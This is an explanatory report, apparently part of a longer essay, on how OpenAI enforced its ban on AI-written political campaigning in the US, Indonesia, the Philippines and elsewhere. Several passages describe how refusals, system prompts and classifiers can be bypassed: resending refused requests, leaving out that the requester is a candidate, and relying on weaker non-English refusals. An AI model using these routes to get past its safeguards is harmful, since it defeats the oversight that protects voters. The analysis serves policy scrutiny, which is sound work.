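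Bawaslu's chair, Rahmat Bagja, said on 30 November 2026 that there were still no rules for AI and that they had to come before any plan for dealing with violations. Habibie (2026), in *Bukan Sekadar Medsos, Bawaslu Bidik AI dan Ekosistem Digital untuk Pemilu 2029*, reports that the agency is also expanding its index of election risks for the 2029 vote to measure disinformation, hate speech and incitement. None of those measures would capture a polite, accurate speech about a collapsed canal. If the new law follows the same approach, or copies the Court's rule on photographs, an app like Pemilu.AI could still sell speeches in 2029 much as it did in 2024. To cover such an app, the law would have to require candidates to disclose AI-written text or regulate the companies that sell it.

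## How the campaigning ban has been enforced in the United States and abroad

No Indonesian law specifically restricted the sale of AI-written speeches, so the practical limits on Pemilu.AI came from the companies that supplied its technology. OpenAI has closed accounts over political use in several countries, but in two well-documented American cases involving openly sold products, it acted only after publicity. Its chatbot was still writing some prohibited campaign messages in September 2026.

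### What each method can see

OpenAI can stop a request earliest by having the model refuse it. Mozilla Foundation (2024) describes two ways to do this. OpenAI can train a model not to comply with certain requests, or it can list them in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. OpenAI writes the system prompt for ChatGPT, but a company using the API supplies its own, so a ban that existed only in ChatGPT's prompt would not apply to an app like Pemilu.AI.

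Trained refusals carry over to the API, but only the text the model receives can trigger them. Suppose the app turns a request from Sari, the hypothetical schoolteacher, into an Indonesian instruction to write a modest speech for rice farmers about a collapsed canal. If the instruction leaves out that she is a candidate, it could equally have come from a village head or a charity. A model trained to refuse mainly on English examples might also refuse less reliably in Indonesian.

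In May 2023 OpenAI told Semafor that it was building a classifier, a separate program that scans text for signs of prohibited use. It would flag requests to ChatGPT for large volumes of text that appeared related to electoral campaigns or lobbying. Such a program can analyse many requests together, so it could detect hundreds of speeches coming from one account even if each looked harmless. To catch Pemilu.AI, it would have had to recognise Indonesian campaign writing and cover the API as well as ChatGPT. Semafor's article does not address either point.

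OpenAI's staff can also review an account by looking at the customer's name, website and stored requests. Mozilla Foundation quotes an OpenAI privacy policy that let the company keep API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, partly to identify abuse. An account review was probably the best way to detect an app whose name means "general election". A reviewer with a translation tool could have worked out what the app sold in a few minutes, but something had to prompt the review first. The reviewer would also have needed the right records, which Microsoft would have held if the app bought its model access through Azure.

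Outsiders can also report a product, but they rarely know which model it uses. A rival could listen to Sari's speech without learning that GPT-4 had drafted it. Journalists knew which models Pemilu.AI used because Rizal told them. Their inquiries also avoid the language problem, since a reporter who writes to OpenAI in English has already done the translation.

### American cases in 2023 and 2024

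OpenAI's first known move against political advertising of its technology involved FiscalNote, a Washington company that supplies data to lobbyists and advocacy groups. FiscalNote had announced in a press release that it would use ChatGPT to make their industry more productive and "enhance political participation." Semafor reported in May 2023 that OpenAI told the company it could not advertise using ChatGPT for politics. FiscalNote replaced those lines with an editor's note limiting ChatGPT to "grassroots advocacy campaigns." It said it had never intended to break the rules and had deleted the text for clarity.

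The press release had described two connected products. VoterVoice helped well-funded interests send hundreds of millions of targeted messages to elected officials. SmartCheck used ChatGPT to coach grassroots groups on their emails, such as on subject lines and the number of links, and OpenAI did not object to it. This distinction resembles the one OpenAI draws in 2026 between helping someone write and mass-producing messages. But the visible result was a reworded press release, and Semafor does not report that OpenAI suspended FiscalNote's access.

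Two months later, Rizal launched Pemilu.AI as a "campaign platform", and Tempo and Indonesia Business Post covered it in English. If OpenAI was searching press releases and news stories for political products, it should have been able to find this one without reading Indonesian.

The Washington Post tested ChatGPT in August 2023 by asking for a message "encouraging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump" and a case to convince a city dweller in their 20s to vote for Biden. ChatGPT answered both requests immediately, according to Engadget. Both should have been easy to catch, since each named a candidate, an audience and the desired vote.

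Kim Malfacini of OpenAI told the Post that the company wanted to avoid accidentally blocking useful material, such as campaigns for disease prevention or marketing for small businesses. This distinction is difficult for a classifier. The Indonesian word *kampanye*, like the English "campaign", can refer to political or non-political campaigns, so a filter that simply looked for the word would also block material for a vaccination drive. But this difficulty doesn't explain why ChatGPT answered the Trump and Biden requests, which were clearly about an election.

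The result was much the same five months later. On 15 January 2024, the day OpenAI published its blog post on that year's elections, the researcher Jesse McCrosky used an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription to generate campaign advertisements tailored to several kinds of American voter. Mozilla Foundation reported that this took about five minutes and no special prompting. McCrosky inferred that OpenAI had not used trained refusals or a system prompt to enforce the ban. The test is weaker evidence about monitoring, because a program that looks for large volumes would have very little to detect in a few advertisements from one subscriber. OpenAI had not responded when Mozilla published.

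### Dean.Bot

That same week OpenAI closed the account of Delphi, an AI startup, over campaigning. Rappler, carrying a Reuters story, described this as OpenAI's first action over misuse of its tools in a political campaign. A super PAC called We Deserve Better had hired Delphi to build Dean.Bot, a voice bot that imitated Dean Phillips, a congressman running for the Democratic presidential nomination. (A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise unlimited money but may not coordinate its spending with a candidate.) Visitors to a website could talk with the bot in real time and saw a notice that it was an AI tool and might get things wrong.

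The Washington Post asked Matt Krisiloff, a founder of the super PAC and former chief of staff to Sam Altman, about OpenAI's prohibitions. He said on Thursday 18 January that he had asked Delphi to replace ChatGPT with open-source models. OpenAI suspended Delphi late on Friday, after the Post published an article pointing out the ban, according to Spectrum News' *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024). Delphi then disabled the bot.

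OpenAI said the developer had been "knowingly violating" rules against political campaigning and against impersonating someone without consent. Delphi said it had mistakenly believed the bot was acceptable. In response to the suspension, it apologised and changed its own terms to bar political organisations and individuals altogether.

Dean.Bot and Pemilu.AI were both political products that a company had built on OpenAI's models for someone else, and reporters had drawn attention to both. But Dean.Bot spoke to voters in a real politician's voice, whereas Pemilu.AI gave candidates drafts to deliver themselves. Since OpenAI cited both campaigning and impersonation, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Delphi would have lost its account for campaigning alone.

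OpenAI acted within about a day of the Post's article on Dean.Bot. Three weeks later, when Reuters asked about several Indonesian tools, OpenAI said an initial review had found no evidence of their use. Several tools would take longer to check than one bot, and OpenAI may have reviewed them again later. The difference is a reason to suspect unequal treatment, but the comparison is based on only one product in each country.

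### The 2026 midterms

By the 2026 American midterm campaign, many candidates were paying OpenAI openly. The Washington Post found 39 congressional candidates who reported buying an OpenAI subscription during the election cycle. Two of them said in their filings that they had used it for advertising. Around 30 political action committees and parties also reported payments. The Republican National Committee spent the most, about $9,700, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026).

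A subscription alone doesn't break OpenAI's rules, which allow campaigns to use its models for internal briefings, translation and everyday writing. The two candidates who declared advertising are much stronger evidence of a breach. The true number is probably higher, because candidates using the free version of ChatGPT have no payment to report. Eric Wilson, a Republican digital strategist, told the Post that people mostly used AI to write emails, advertising copy and scripts, and that nobody was going to go around saying so.

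Research on campaigns' published material also suggests that use is rising. For *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber collected text and images from the websites, X accounts and emails of American candidates between 2023 and 2025, starting from a list of 12,977 names. Detectable AI content increased significantly over the period, and campaigns often failed to disclose it. Challengers produced more than incumbents, which fits the argument that these tools appeal to candidates with fewer advantages. The detection software can make mistakes and does not show whether a campaign used OpenAI's models or a competitor's.

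When the Post tested ChatGPT again in late July and early August, the chatbot wrote several fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran running for office. When the reporters repeated the prompt around the start of September, ChatGPT refused to target a demographic group and offered general fundraising language instead. In another test, it wrote an email asking for donations to a particular candidate, then rejected the same prompt later that day.

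In both tests, ChatGPT first complied and later refused. OpenAI may have tightened its safeguards between the summer and September, perhaps because of the Post's questions. The change within one day could simply be chance, since language models generate text partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time.

Inconsistent refusals are a weak barrier to an app, because its software can resend the request. If a model refused a certain request half the time, and each attempt was independent, three attempts would have an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of producing at least one answer. Sari would see only the finished speech. OpenAI could reduce the problem by using a classifier to flag accounts with repeated refusals.

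Unclear rules also made consistent enforcement harder. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* contrasted OpenAI's formal ban on any use for political campaigning with its election page, which prohibited only messaging at scale and seemed to allow other campaign uses. ChatGPT should have refused the donation email under the formal ban, but the election page might have allowed a single email that a person would check and send. Wilson complained to the Post that a campaign could use ChatGPT to develop a policy on early-childhood education but not to write a social media post promoting it.

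On 20 October 2026 OpenAI updated its election page and repeated the ban on scaled campaign messaging, which it said included images and video. Most of the other changes were about voting. ChatGPT now gave American users registration and polling information from the nonprofit Democracy Works, and it had live vote counts from The Associated Press for the United States and Brazil. When users asked for pictures of election interference, it drew cartoons so that nobody would mistake them for photographs.

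Eight days later, news came that OpenAI was starting an Election Operations Center, or "war room", for the midterms. It was meant to stop the company's models from acting in a rogue way or people from using them against its terms, Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*. The center was to stay active until all votes were counted. Josh Lawson, OpenAI's head of civic and strategic risk, said it would bring teams together to respond quickly and enforce the company's policies, according to WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026).

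A team like this could decide complaints faster, as an election requires. But Lawson's examples were about deepfakes, deceptive pictures and voting information. OpenAI's election page has a similar emphasis, and its grounds for action include interfering with the election process, discouraging participation and misleading people about where AI content came from. An app that openly sells truthful speeches does none of those things, even if it breaks the campaigning rule.

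### Bans outside the United States

OpenAI has published reports on the misuse of its models since February 2024, and many of the cases are foreign. The reports mostly cover cyberattacks, scams and covert influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. Investigators have to uncover a deception to catch a covert operation, but the seller's own website may be enough to identify an openly sold campaign app. The difficulty with such an app is deciding whether it breaks the rules and then acting on the decision.

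OpenAI's May 2024 report included STOIC, an Israeli company that posted comments about India's election that criticised the governing BJP and praised the opposition Congress party, according to GZERO Media's *Generative influence*. OpenAI was therefore evidently watching for at least some misuse in India, Rizal's next intended market. That July, it banned accounts in Rwanda that had been involved in posting election comments on X, according to Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI*.

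Later reports show OpenAI still working to counter such operations. In February 2026, it said ChatGPT had refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). That August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* reported that the company had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts promoting a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

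The closest foreign case to Pemilu.AI is from the Philippines. OpenAI's *Operation "High Five"* (2025) connects banned ChatGPT accounts to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company. The users had ChatGPT analyse social media posts about political events and suggest themes for replies. They then generated comments in bulk on each theme, usually of up to ten words, in English and Taglish (a mixture of Tagalog and English). Most praised President Ferdinand "Bongbong" Marcos or criticised Vice-President Sara Duterte.

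Dozens of TikTok accounts posted the comments under videos from five channels the operation ran, and other comments appeared under news stories on Facebook. OpenAI counted at least thousands of comments. Those it found had at most single-digit likes, replies or shares, and most had none. The users also had ChatGPT write sales pitches for the operation. After the ban, they apparently tried several times to come back. Comm&Sense had not answered a request for comment when the Inquirer published *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov’t drive*.

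Like Pemilu.AI, the Philippine service was commercial, analysed local social media and produced political text about domestic affairs. But it passed off its comments as the views of ordinary people, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) lists the case under covert operations. Nothing in the published descriptions of Pemilu.AI suggests that it used fake commenters, and Sari would have given her speech under her own name. The Philippine ban is therefore evidence that OpenAI acts against deception by a marketing firm in Southeast Asia, but it doesn't show how OpenAI would treat an honest firm.

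OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a similar mix of commercial and covert activity. The operation originated in Russia, targeted Africa and the United Kingdom, and appeared to OpenAI to be the work of a marketing company.

| Case | Business involved | OpenAI's objection | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiscalNote, 2023 | Advocacy software, openly sold | Advertising ChatGPT for politics | Reworded press release |
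| Dean.Bot, 2024 | AI startup hired by a super PAC | Campaigning and impersonation | Account suspended |
| Pemilu.AI, 2024 | Campaign app, openly sold | None made public | Review with no published outcome |
| STOIC, 2024 | Israeli company | Covert influence | Activity disrupted |
| High Five, 2025 | Philippine marketing firm | Covert influence | Accounts banned |
| Stop News, 2025 | Apparently a Russian marketing company | Covert influence | Accounts banned |

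The three covert cases at the bottom of the table are all foreign, while the two openly offered products that OpenAI is known to have challenged are both American. This may partly reflect how OpenAI publishes its decisions. Its threat reports focus on malicious use, so an unannounced suspension of an honest campaign app in Jakarta or Nairobi might never appear in them.

### Whether enforcement is weaker abroad

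In its article on FiscalNote, Semafor asked how well OpenAI could enforce its policies in languages other than English, and whether ChatGPT would be easier to abuse in elections outside the West. It also noted that OpenAI did not publish regular figures on how often it caught violators. The later threat reports only partly fill that gap, because they describe selected cases but not how often OpenAI catches violations.

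Hours before Indonesia voted, Duffy argued more broadly that companies cannot foresee everything millions of users will do with their tools, and that their need for revenue can conflict with their own rules. Users also live under very different political norms, so people disagree about what counts as misuse. Duffy doubted that any digital platform had ever enforced its rules equally worldwide. Using Rizal's app as an example, Duffy asked readers whether they would class it as campaigning if they had to decide for OpenAI, and what they would do if they heard that Rizal planned to take it to India.

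Duffy gives no figures comparing enforcement across countries, and some of these reasons, such as the difficulty of predicting what users will do, would weaken enforcement anywhere. The argument about differing norms applies more to foreign elections, because a reviewer in California may not know how Indonesian candidates normally campaign. Duffy's remedy therefore includes support for local experts, journalists and election authorities who can explain how people are using the tools.

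The strongest argument against the charge of neglect is that enforcement was also poor in the United States. In the tests of 2023, 2024 and 2026, ChatGPT wrote prohibited messages in English about American politicians. American companies also sell campaign writing openly. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* mentions Quiller, which is building a platform to help campaigns produce fundraising emails and texts faster, and Chorus AI and BattlegroundAI, which offer tools to generate social media advertisements. It is unclear which models these companies use, so they may have nothing to do with OpenAI.

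The Philippine case also weakens the language explanation, since OpenAI identified political comments written partly in Tagalog. The English in the comments or the firm's sales pitches may have helped, and a ChatGPT account shows the user's own requests more directly than an app's account does. Generally weak enforcement therefore seems the safer explanation for most of the record. Neglect of foreign elections could still have made enforcement worse in Indonesia, and the main evidence for this is the quick ban on Dean.Bot.

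A fairly cheap experiment could test whether enforcement depends on language. Researchers would write matching campaign requests in English and Indonesian and send each one many times through ChatGPT and the API. If ChatGPT refused 60 of 100 English requests and 58 of 100 Indonesian ones, the gap could easily be chance, but if it refused 60 and 20, Indonesian campaigns would clearly be getting less scrutiny. Asking about both American and Indonesian candidates in each language would show whether the gap came from the language or the country. The Post got contradictory results on a single day, so trying each prompt once would not be enough.

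Refusal tests can't measure how OpenAI treats the companies behind apps. Outsiders would need its records of complaints about campaign products in each country, including how long it took to review them, what it decided and how many reviewers could read the local language. A long delay in handling Indonesian complaints would suggest neglect only if OpenAI handled similar American complaints faster. The makers of openly sold American campaign tools could help by disclosing which models they use. If several had run on OpenAI's models for years without enforcement, its apparent inaction over Pemilu.AI would look much less like a failure specific to Indonesia.
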